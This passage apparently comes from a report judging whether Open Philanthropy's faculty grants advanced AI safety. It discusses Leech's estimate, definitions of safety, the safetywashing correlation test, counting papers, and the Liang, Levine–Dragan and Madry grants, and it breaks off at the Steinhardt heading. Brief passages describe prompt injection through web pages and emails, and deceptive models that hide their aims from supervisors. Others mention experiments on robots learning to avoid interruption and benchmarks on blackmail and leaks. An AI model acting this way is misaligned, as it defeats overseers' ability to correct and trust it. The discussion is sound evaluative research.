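Suppose C is 0.9, CS is 0.05, S is 0.02 and SL is 0.1 (these are illustrative values, not Leech's). SR is then 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02), or 0.65%, which is equivalent to 585 of 90,000 researchers. Leech assumed that this work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at AGI, which leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. He cited a review of safety papers from 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community. So in this example, academics who weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe contribute about as much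 as the people who were. If SL were 0.01 instead of 0.1, they would contribute the equivalent of 12 dedicated researchers.

Leech was confident that the academic contribution was substantial but had little confidence in his particular estimates. He later wrote of the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

His argument is a poor reason to pay for more of the same work. If a dollar of ordinary reliability research does a fifth as much good as a dollar of dedicated research, then even a grant with a redirected share of 100% does a fifth as much good as the same money given to a dedicated group, assuming similar costs. Leech deliberately chose a high discount to show that academia mattered even on pessimistic assumptions, and he left out some of its advantages, such as senior researchers who can train junior ones. A funder that used a lower discount would value the grants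 more.

### The replies to Leech

Buck Shlegeris, a dedicated safety researcher, replied to Leech that researchers like himself had done about 70% of the work by value, which implied a discount well above Leech's 80%. With the illustrative inputs and 110 dedicated researchers, an 80% discount gives academics about 52% of the total value, and the discount has to be about 92% to bring their share down to 30%. Shlegeris thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right.

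Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples against him. Leech had listed nine useful academic ideas from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what someone wants from how they behave, and then two recent contributions by dedicated researchers that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he had come across. He agreed that measuring value would be better than counting researchers, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way.

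Another participant was very unsure how much motive matters, and thought that someone who studies a relevant problem without knowing about catastrophic risk might do 10% less useful work on it, or 98% less. The 585 academics in the example would then do as much useful work as about 527 or 12 academics who knew about the risk. The participant found the 98% figure hopeful, because it would mean that getting academics to work on these problems for the right reasons could achieve a great deal. A grant could then be valuable even if it changed only how a professor thinks about the topics she already studies.

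Research can also share a topic name with safety work without helping it much. Leech thought transparency, which gives people more direct access to what a system has learned, was the clearest case of research that helps with everything. It was a core part of six of the eleven AGI alignment proposals in a survey he cited. A later commenter, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, believed that over 90% of research on explaining models had very little value for understanding how they work. In the commenter's view, most of it aimed to increase users' trust, often without checking whether the trust was deserved. If the commenter is right, counting every paper on explanation as transparency research would greatly overstate SL.

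The same commenter criticized Open Philanthropy for funding alignment work on current methods that was no longer neglected. Hospitals and software companies can't sell models that fail on unfamiliar data, so they already pay people to fix them. This complaint differs from Shlegeris's. Robustness research could apply fully to advanced AI and still be a bad use of a donor's money, because companies will do it anyway.

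The model also counts only benefits. It subtracts nothing for bringing dangerous systems closer, even though about 69% of the relevant work in the illustrative example is capabilities research with a side benefit for safety. One critic of Leech preferred to judge research by whether it advances safety more than capabilities, and thought nearly all dedicated safety work did but most academic AI research did not. The critic also doubted the value of verification, one of the four topics in Liang's 2017 grant. To verify a program, researchers need an exact specification of what it should do, and nobody can write one for "answers a question in English correctly" or "doesn't manipulate us". When another participant objected that Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were pursuing such methods for safety, the critic clarified that the methods might become useful once other safety research had supplied the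 specifications.

Some philosophers argue that safety work can do harm. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares it to giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall. The chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. Similarly, a reliable system may stay in use until it is powerful enough for its first failure to be a disaster. The argument assumes that failure is certain, that later failures are worse, and that safety measures delay the first one. It depends mainly on the first assumption. If a measure instead halves the chance of failure, it reduces the expected damage unless it at least doubles the harm when failure comes.

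Leech expected academia to do more safety research over time, perhaps eventually far more than the dedicated field. One participant thought academia might never get involved while industry did, and Leech later agreed that industry would play the bigger role. The dedicated field has since grown from about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022, according to McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, to about 600 in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Neither count covers ordinary academic research, so they can't show whether Leech's forecast came true.

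The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini pointed out in *What Is AI Safety?* that anyone who justifies experiments on present systems by their effect on future catastrophes must also assume that present and future systems are similar enough for the lessons to apply. They thought the plausibility of this assumption would vary from case to case. A single value of SL hides that variation, so it helps to consider each topic separately.

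### Adversarial robustness

Early research on adversarial robustness mostly concerned image classifiers. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker could alter a picture only slightly and that the correct label would stay the same, so they could count how often the classifier got it wrong. An attacker can write anything to a language model, and the developer may want to rule out a whole range of answers instead of getting one right. Agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web or running code, can also be attacked through the material they read. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them while working for someone else.

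Defenses built for small changes to pixels are unlikely to carry over directly to language models, but the way of testing them does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe an evaluation as starting with a threat model, which spells out the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Red-teaming, in which testers play ill-intentioned users, applies the same idea to conditions like those a model will face after release. A doctoral student who learned to attack image classifiers in 2018 would have needed new techniques for language models, but would already have known how to define an attacker and why a defense that stops one attack may fail against the next.

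Ordinary reliability research is most clearly relevant to misuse. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) named four areas of risk from AGI: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They concentrated on the first two. Against misuse, they proposed restricting access to dangerous capabilities, monitoring how people use the model, and building safeguards into the model itself. These measures do little good if a determined user can easily get around them. Anca Dragan, who shared the 2017 Berkeley grant with Levine, is listed as a contributor to the plan.

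Researchers disagree more about misalignment. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog post about preventing large-scale harm, describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than a love of humanity. If that is all alignment requires, making models follow reasonable instructions under pressure is a large part of the problem. If Shlegeris is right that the core problems need focused attention, reliability research would play a smaller role, because a robust system that has learned the wrong goal will pursue it in more situations. Another commenter on Leech's post argued that alignment and robustness complement each other, so success at one can't make up for failure at the other. On that reasoning, a field with many robustness researchers and few people studying goals would gain more from adding someone who studies goals than from adding another robustness researcher.

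Open Philanthropy's seven grants for adversarial robustness probably paid for work with some value against catastrophic risk, mainly against misuse. This conclusion depends on the labs or their students having moved on from images.

### Calibrated uncertainty

Calibrating a model means making its stated confidence match how often it is right. Early work on calibration usually tested classifiers, which chose from a fixed list of labels, on questions whose answers researchers already knew. A language model's answer may contain five claims, one of them false, and the reader can't tell from a single confidence figure which one to check. Small uncertainties also accumulate over an agent's steps, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right completes all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

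An agent can hand cases it is unsure about to a person, just as a lender's model can. In the radiology clinics, the commenter's team had to build extra models to spot unusual images and check that each one showed the right body part. Developers filter the inputs and outputs of language models, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat as an application of anomaly detection, the study of how to recognize inputs outside a system's intended range. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* ranks detection above prevention, which would make this work more valuable than its reputation suggests.

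Calibration is averaged over many decisions, so it can miss rare catastrophic errors. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, reports 99% confidence in each, and gets 9,900 right. It is perfectly calibrated whether the 100 errors are misspelled names or unauthorized bank transfers.

Researchers also need correct answers to measure calibration, and they may not have them for systems that know more than their supervisors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe scalable oversight research, which addresses this problem. One technique is debate, in which a model defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person who couldn't have judged the answer alone decides which side won. Researchers can test such techniques with "sandwiching". They pick a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and the expert then checks how well the supervisor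 did. The same setup could test whether a model's stated confidence helps a person who can't check its answers. That would make calibration research more relevant to advanced systems, though researchers would still have to hope that the results hold where no expert exists.

Deception is a harder problem for calibration than for robustness. A model that covertly pursues its own aims could report its confidence accurately on every test question and still mislead people later. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, many researchers worry that observing behavior won't provide strong enough guarantees about such systems, which is one reason to study their internal workings. Calibration research mostly helps with honest mistakes, so how much it reduces catastrophic risk depends on how much of that risk comes from mistakes rather than from systems that work against their supervisors.

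### Fairness

Early fairness researchers often studied systems that make decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, and assumed they could identify the relevant groups and measure how the system treated each one. Their methods still apply when a language model screens job applications, but are harder to apply when it writes stories or gives advice, because there may be no single decision to compare across groups.

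Fairness research could plausibly help against catastrophic risk indirectly, though few researchers would expect a formula for equal error rates to stop an AI system from escaping human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what is in their training data. A good way of filtering out one kind of material may therefore help with the other. They also note that on some accounts, whether an algorithm discriminates depends on how it reaches a decision as well as on what it decides. An auditor looking for that kind of discrimination needs to see inside the model, as does an auditor looking for hidden aims.

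Leech counted parts of algorithmic fairness as relevant to alignment but did not estimate how large those parts were. McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and described bias and the safety of self-driving cars as short-term problems that it tends not to focus on. Fairness researchers also disagree about whether anyone can measure fairness at all, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this affects whether the work is about reducing harm.

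Of the three topics, fairness probably overlaps least with catastrophic risk. This matters when deciding what counts as AI safety, because fairness researchers can reduce serious harms without reducing catastrophic risk. It has little bearing on how to judge Open Philanthropy's main faculty grants, since none was explicitly for fairness.

### How wide the term should be

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety research. The broadest covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A second restricts the field mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The third treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, with methods such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. The engineering definition fits robustness and calibration research well but excludes theoretical work on whether AI systems would seek power, as well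 as most proposals for regulation.

They favor the broadest definition, partly because most technical work on safety consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. They also dislike that, of two papers reporting similar experiments, the narrow definition could include only the one that presents its results as lessons for future systems. Researchers who add that framing will tend to be those who already worry about catastrophe, so the narrow definition selects people for their beliefs. Critics of relabeling notice the same gap between a paper's framing and its contents, but they worry about professors who add the framing without believing it.

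Someone concerned about extinction might object that the broad definition would draw money away from preventing it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would still get priority if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect other work does more. They want funders to be open to projects that never mention catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had already partly done this by funding robustness research whose value did not depend on predictions about AGI.

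Their definition classifies research by what researchers aim at, so it is a poor guide for a funder that cares about results. It includes a sincere project that achieves nothing but excludes a capabilities paper that happens to make advanced AI easier to control, even though that paper counts in the first term of Leech's formula. A donor can accept their definition and still need a separate estimate of how much each project lowers catastrophic risk.

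Other definitions of safety cover different things. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and associates it with settings without an adversary, which seems to put adversarial robustness under security. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) objects that the term doesn't appear to require transparency, so a developer could call a system safe even if it does structural harm that is hard to see.

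The choice of definition strongly affects which faculty grants appear to have gone to safety researchers. Using his narrow definition, McAleese listed technical groups with a total of 277 researchers (range 99 to 558). He attributed eight to Steinhardt and seven to Krueger. He did not list Liang, Bengio, Madry or the other professors with robustness grants separately, though his "other" category may include some of their students. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a robustness lab that set out to reduce harm would count in full.

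## How to judge the safety relevance of a funded lab's papers

After a funder has settled on a definition of AI safety, an assessor would work out which papers a particular grant paid for and then judge whether they lower catastrophic risk.

### Linking papers to a grant

Most machine learning papers list their funders in the acknowledgments. An assessor can search a professor's papers for the funder's name, which for these grants is "Open Philanthropy", "Good Ventures" or, since late 2025, "Coefficient Giving".

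A funder's name in a paper's acknowledgments doesn't show how much credit the funder deserves. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether tests of AI models measure what their designers claim. One of the eleven authors, Angelina Wang, thanked Coefficient Giving, Mastercard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a Microsoft fellowship. Another, Sanmi Koyejo, thanked nine funders, including the National Science Foundation and OpenAI. Readers can't tell from these acknowledgments how much of Coefficient Giving's money went into the paper.

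How an assessor divides credit among funders can greatly change the result. Suppose a lab publishes 20 papers that each thank the same five funders. Each funder can claim all 20 papers if it gets full credit, but only four if the funders share credit equally. Neither figure measures how many papers would not exist without the grant, which requires comparing the lab with similar labs.

The search also misses papers. Researchers forget to thank funders, and some papers come out years after the money runs out. Labs also produce software, failed experiments and trained students, which a search of papers doesn't find. The lab could supply its own list, but a professor who hopes for a renewal has a reason to include anything that looks relevant. A better check is to ask which students the grant paid and read what they wrote.

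### The dispute over $16.7 million

A critic who skips this step can judge the wrong papers. Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy made three grants totaling $16.7 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a group led by Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing. That was more than all fifteen of the main faculty grants together. In July 2024 a pseudonymous forum user, defun (2024), claimed in *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?* to have read most of the group's research and could not see why the funder thought it a good use of money. Defun named two of Thompson's papers and thought the more recent one seemed irrelevant to existential risk.

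Other users pointed out that neither paper acknowledged Open Philanthropy. Peter Slattery, who disclosed that he was affiliated with the group, added that much of the funded work might not have started or come out yet. The largest grant, made in March 2022, was $13,277,348 over four years. Open Philanthropy said that Thompson would use it to hire staff and expand his lab, and that it was for "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing", so nobody should have expected papers on making models safer.

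defun replied that a group's old papers are some guide to its new ones, and that the grants came from the funder's program on potential risks from advanced AI, so it was fair to call them AI safety grants. Both points have some force. The funder did file the grants there, and an assessor may reasonably ask how economic modeling prevents a catastrophe. One defender answered that expert forecasters would learn little from the group's model of when companies would automate visual tasks, but that economists and policymakers might take it seriously because it came from an academic. To test that claim, an assessor would have to find out whether policymakers used the work. A few people who had no quarrel with the research were still surprised by its price.

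Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied, since its *Massachusetts Institute of Technology AI Trends and Impacts Research* (2025) records a further $3.6 million for the group. That is weak evidence of the work's value, because defun had questioned the funder's judgment.

### Motive, topic, ratings, citations and use

Once the assessor has the right papers, the quickest test is whether they mention catastrophic risk, but this can mislead in both directions. A professor can easily add such a sentence, while Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately left existential risk implicit. One LessWrong contributor spent about two hours on academic labs' papers and websites, trying to summarize their work, and found the research fairly easy to describe but the motives hard to work out.

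Sorting by topic is practical for thousands of papers at a time. But a topic such as adversarial robustness includes papers of very different value, and the professor usually chooses the keywords.

Expert raters can judge a paper by more than its keywords. But they sometimes disagree, as Open Philanthropy's advisors did over Liang's plan, and they may recognize the authors. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* that people treat work as safety research by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. A careful assessor would therefore hide names and acknowledgments, use several raters, and publish how often they agreed.

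If safety researchers cite a paper, at least one person in the field has probably read it. But they share much of their work on forums, which ordinary citation counts don't cover, and they will fail to cite useful papers if they neglect mainstream conferences. Total citations are a poor substitute because they measure how well known a researcher is among academics in general. One commenter in the MIT dispute held it against Thompson that he had fewer than 2,000.

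Adoption by an AI developer is better evidence that a paper had some practical effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was to make anything safer. According to Desai and colleagues, companies releasing a new model often report only one measure of bias, the accuracy score from a benchmark called BBQ. A typical question is which of Maria and John is strong, given only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on this score matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, so the safety measure that companies adopted may mostly measure reasoning.

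### The correlation test

Ren and his co-authors, who included Hendrycks, wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's intuitions. They checked whether a given safety benchmark mostly tracks general capability, as Hendrycks and Woodside had found with the detection of unfamiliar pictures. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests of capability. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and their main results come from 26 chat models.
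2. Rescale each test so that the models' average is 0 and their variance is 1. This stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating the rest.
3. Combine the rescaled scores into one capabilities score per model, giving each test a weight.
4. Correlate the capabilities scores with the models' scores on the safety benchmark, after reversing any benchmark on which a low score is the safe one.

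If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, its capabilities score is

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

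The correlation in the last step is Spearman's, which compares rankings. If *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on safety. Four models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

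Ren and colleagues decided what counts as high by looking at how well the capability tests agreed with each other. The average was 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is about as close to general capability as another capability test. They treated anything under 40% as low. For image models and calibration, they used accuracy instead of the capabilities score.

| Area | High correlation | Low or negative correlation |
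|---|---|---|
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | |
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in games) −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, unambiguous questions 76.8% | BBQ, ambiguous questions −37.3%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, Discrim-Eval 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA 77.7%, QuALITY 88.8% | |
| Calibration of language models | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
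| Attacks on language models | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5% | Human-written jailbreaks −31.4%, automated GCG attacks −28.4% |
| Attacks on image models | ImageNet-A 97.9% | PGD −41.8% |
| Knowledge useful for weapons | | Biology −87.5%, chemistry −81.1%, cyberattacks −86.0% |

About half of the benchmarks had high correlations. The robustness results matter most for the faculty grants, because seven of those grants were for robustness research. ImageNet-A is a fixed set of natural photographs that are difficult for image models, and more accurate models do better on it. PGD alters a picture step by step to fool the particular model under attack, and greater accuracy didn't help against it. Two labs with the same words in their grant descriptions could therefore be doing work that would get very different results on the test.

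Calibration was one of Liang's topics, and there the choice of metric decides the result. The Brier score, on which lower is better, is the sum of two parts:

(calibration error)² + refinement.

The refinement part of the Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though it isn't. Using the Brier score to compare methods on one model may show something about calibration, but using it to compare different models will mostly show which is more accurate.

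Ren and colleagues list "optimizing grant applications" among the causes of safetywashing, along with companies' public relations and the habit of trusting famous names. They had no data on grants, so the idea that applicants relabel their work as safety research remains a suspicion. But an assessor can use their method to check whether a funded lab's main results rest on a benchmark where any larger model would have scored better.

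### Objections and newer results

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post summarizing the paper, raised several problems in the comments. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety methods to apply, so safety and capability can rise together without either causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by testing more models with special safety training. One of Ren's co-authors agreed that the figures depend on the models tested and don't show causation, but defended them as a practical starting point.

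The choice of models can greatly affect the results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a study of tests for AI agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They also found that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40, though chance could explain the change. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which is enough to count against ETHICS and the Brier score but too few to put much weight on the difference between 35% and 45%.

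A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as the models it tests. On R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that the official score correlated with MMLU, a common test of knowledge, at 0.76, while the share of harmless records a model labeled correctly correlated with it at only 0.16. A more basic fault of the official score is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690, outscoring five of the 21 models they tested.

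Negative correlations are also hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues reversed the scores on weapons knowledge, so a model that knows less scores higher. The benchmark's correlation with capability is −87.5%, as strong as QuALITY's but in the opposite direction. A company still can't use the benchmark for safetywashing, because making a model more capable won't raise its score. When Desai and colleagues tested what an individual benchmark measures, they looked only at the size of the correlation and ignored its sign. Sometimes a more capable model should get a worse score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which could produce a harmful weapon design that GPT-2 couldn't.

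A low correlation doesn't prove quality either, since random numbers would also have one. Another check is whether two benchmarks for the same danger agree. Wang and colleagues found one pair that did. After they adjusted for knowledge, models that refused or failed harmful tasks as agents also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Such agreement seems uncommon. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks labeled with the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Their results held for models released before and after October 2024. They cautioned that concepts such as bias may have several parts, in which case two sound benchmarks could disagree.

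### What a high correlation leaves open

A paper can be relevant to safety even if its benchmark is a poor measure of safety. If a new training method raises one model's ETHICS score but not its capabilities score, the lab gets credit for the whole gain under Hendrycks and Woodside's formula, even if the two scores are closely correlated across other models. Ren and colleagues accepted that researchers can control for capability in this way, but doubted that they would keep doing so. Early work on robustness to corrupted images had used such controls, but later researchers dropped them.

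A successful safety method could cause a high correlation with capability. If every developer adopted a way of training that made models more honest as they became more capable, honesty would track capability. The post summarizing the paper described this as the ideal outcome. An assessor who measured the correlation afterward might conclude that greater capability would have solved the problem without the lab's work. Using models from when the lab began would be fairer, especially since TruthfulQA seems to have been less correlated with capability among weaker models.

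Some benchmarks also have a purpose that the test doesn't examine. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was released in the hope that researchers would use it to study scalable oversight, where the important result is how well the human supervisor does. The correlation describes models answering alone. Ren and colleagues replied that in practice researchers used such datasets mainly to make models better at answering questions. An assessor can settle this for a particular paper by checking whether the lab measured how well the supervisor did or how well the model answered alone.

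Many papers have no suitable benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers because those subjects had no well-established benchmarks, and a theoretical paper has no scores to correlate. For papers that can be tested, a high correlation mostly suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve. That gives a donor a reason to fund something else, but it doesn't show that the work was useless.

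### Counting safety papers

To judge whether a funded lab publishes an unusual amount of safety research, an assessor needs to know how much the field publishes. Several groups have counted safety papers, with totals ranging from 80 to about 56,000.

| Source | Where they looked | What they counted | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | AI companies | Technical work against large-scale accidents or misuse | 80 |
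| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 9,439 papers on generative AI, 2020 to early 2025 | Safety and reliability research, before and after a product's release | 1,178 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Papers that match safety keywords and pass a check by a language model | 3,483 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | English-language articles, 2019 to 2024 | Articles it classes as AI safety | about 56,000 |

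Much of the spread comes from searching different sources. The last figure is an estimate from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Safety*, which counts 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the world total. Definitions also matter. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used a narrow definition and a manual review. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) included policy work and ordinary reliability, and found 383 company papers, nearly five times as many as the 2024 study, though the two did not cover the same companies and years.

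Sorting papers by keyword can give odd results. Roytburg and Miller wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and classed a paper as purely about safety only if it matched no ethics keywords. A paper with nine safety terms and one ethics term therefore went into the mixed group, which contains 609 of the 3,483 papers.

A broad search brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. Many of the papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of peer-reviewed AI safety work were about safe reinforcement learning, and the prominent terms included "robust", "control" and "explore". *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten venues and records each safety paper's subfield, methods and kind of evidence. Readers who disagree about what counts as safety research need that detail to apply their own definition.

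An assessor has to use one definition of safety research throughout. Safety papers make up about 3.4% of Roytburg and Miller's collection and 12.5% of the papers on generative AI. If a funder counted its labs' papers by the broad definition and compared the result with the lower figure, typical labs could appear to produce safety papers at nearly four times the normal rate.

### Four questions to ask about a paper

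An assessor with limited time could put four questions to each paper:

1. Would the lab have done this work anyway?
2. Does it address a failure that could be catastrophic?
3. Does it advance capabilities more than safety?
4. Has anyone used it?

Desai and colleagues' paper makes a convenient trial, although Coefficient Giving's support for Wang is not one of the fifteen main faculty grants.

The work would probably have gone ahead without the funding. Three authors worked at Microsoft Research, the lead author did part of the project as an intern there, and the team had many other funders. The experiments took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, a modest amount of computing. An assessor should ask Wang whether the money paid for her time on the project.

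The paper bears only indirectly on catastrophe. A developer that trusts a misleading safety score might release a dangerous system, and the study's benchmarks include tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. But the clearest failures Desai and colleagues found were in tests of bias. A rater concerned only with extinction would give the paper partial credit, and one who used Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of safety would give it more.

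The danger of advancing capabilities is small because the team trained no new model. They released a large set of existing models' answers and scores. Developers could use it to design better capability tests, but this would only slightly affect the pace of AI.

The paper came out in September 2026, so it is too early to say whether anyone has used it. In two years, an assessor could check whether companies still report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

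## What four funded labs produced

Four of the main faculty grants suit these questions because they show different ways of paying a professor. Percy Liang at Stanford had an open agenda. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley wrote a detailed proposal, so an assessor can compare their plans with their earlier work. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, already cared about long-term risk. Aleksander Madry at MIT received the largest of the seven grants for adversarial robustness.

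The four labs aren't a random sample. Each lab's grant was more than $1.1 million, while the median of the fifteen main grants was $730,000. Zico Kolter's $330,000 at Carnegie Mellon was more typical of the robustness grants, and Good Ventures described Ludwig Schmidt's $730,000 at the University of Washington as support for early-career research. Levine, Dragan and Madry have also taken prominent jobs in industry, which makes their grants more interesting to follow. This selection will make it seem more common than it is for funded professors to gain influence over how companies build AI.

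Grant records and careers are better evidence of what each lab planned and what its leader did next than of what the lab discovered. Any estimate of how much research the money bought is provisional until someone traces the papers and students it funded in all four labs.

### Percy Liang

Liang had already worked on safety before 2017. His 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute overlapped with two of his four topics, robustness and calibration, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it was "highly confident" he understood and shared its interests and values. A third topic, natural-language supervision, fit the research he was already known for, on how computers process language. He could probably have found other funding for some of this work.

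The grant may still have changed his research. Open Philanthropy intended to keep discussing its disagreements with him, and to include its advisors, other grantees and AI research organizations. Those discussions could have led him to choose different problems within robustness, which a count of papers by topic would not show.

Of the four topics, natural-language supervision bore most directly on catastrophic risk but was also the likeliest to advance capabilities.

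Open Philanthropy's open-ended relationship with Liang later moved far from the original plan. Liang leads HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which puts language models through many tests of capabilities, safety and fairness. None of the four original topics was a general test of language models. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces grant records, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 for an additional engineer on HELM. The award followed the 2021 renewal of Liang's grant, so HELM is not a direct product of the 2017 money.

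The funder's description of HELM openly named fairness, along with two other things the project measures, although a critic might still call HELM fairness research paid for under a safety program.

A broad set of tests can help developers and regulators learn what a model can do before they decide how to restrict it. Public capability scores also give companies something to compete on, as ImageNet did for image recognition. HELM's practical influence should be easier to check than a theoretical paper's, because anyone can see whether a developer reports HELM scores.

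### Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan

At Berkeley, Levine and Dragan set out to study what happens when a robot pursues a badly specified goal. They wanted to know how far existing learning methods would exploit simple instructions, and what other problems would arise that were not predicted in the AI safety literature. They also planned to test existing remedies and look for simple signs that a robot was misbehaving.

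Their proposal cited 15 earlier papers, eight for Levine's work and seven for Dragan's. These papers give an unusually clear picture of the two professors' research before they were funded.

| Planned research | Closest earlier work in the proposal | How new it was |
|---|---|---|
| Watch robots that learn continuously for ways of exploiting a badly specified goal | Levine's robots that learned to grasp and push objects | New measurements on familiar robots |
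| Interrupt robots and see whether they learn to avoid it | Dragan's theoretical analysis of whether a robot would let people switch it off | A physical test of existing theory |
| Record how untrained people try to correct a robot | Dragan's method for learning goals from physical contact with people | Partly a continuation |
| Improve ways of estimating uncertainty and inferring people's goals | Levine's papers on inferring goals, which began in 2010, and one on uncertainty | Mostly a continuation |

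In an old experiment in Levine's lab, a robot found a good way to grasp rubber erasers early in its training, then overwhelmingly chose them over other objects. A robot that chooses what to explore also chooses the data it learns from, so an early success can distort its later behavior. Based on this result, Levine and Dragan proposed to study such habits systematically and find out when they could do harm.

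In the oversight experiments, people would either stop the robot or physically guide it through the task. The researchers wanted to see how long a robot took to learn ways to avoid this, how people could recognize them, and whether a method that worked on one person worked on others. Evidence that robots learned to avoid interruption would support a prediction that had until then been mostly theoretical. A negative result would be only mildly reassuring, because the robots might have been too limited to find a way.

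This plan was more likely to advance capabilities than the robustness grants were. Levine and Dragan argued that many failures would appear only in fairly complex surroundings, so they first needed robots that could cope with such surroundings. They expected to build "substantially more complex capabilities" in the first year. An assessor should therefore separate the papers that measured misbehavior from those that only reported a better robot. If most only reported a better robot, the grant paid largely for ordinary robotics, whatever Levine and Dragan intended.

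The two professors also had different research backgrounds. Dragan was on the founding team of Stuart Russell's safety center and had already worked on the mathematics of value alignment and on reducing the side effects of badly specified goals. Levine's cited papers were mostly about teaching robots to see, move and infer goals. With the same 20% commitment, Dragan could therefore have continued her existing safety research while Levine took up a new subject.

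In an undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's page *Anca Dragan*, Dragan called herself "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI anytime soon, so she did not share the forecast that motivates many people in the field. But she worried that people couldn't design AI agents to avoid harmful side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even with capable but narrow tools. A funder that picked grantees by their predictions about AGI might have passed her over.

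The two researchers expected their experimental methods to outlast their findings, and wrote that researchers would go on doing empirical safety tests of this kind even if future systems turned out very different. If other labs used the interruption experiments, that would be good evidence that the two researchers were right. Citations to the robot-learning papers would be weaker evidence, since most people who cite such papers want robots that learn faster.

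### Jacob Steinhardt

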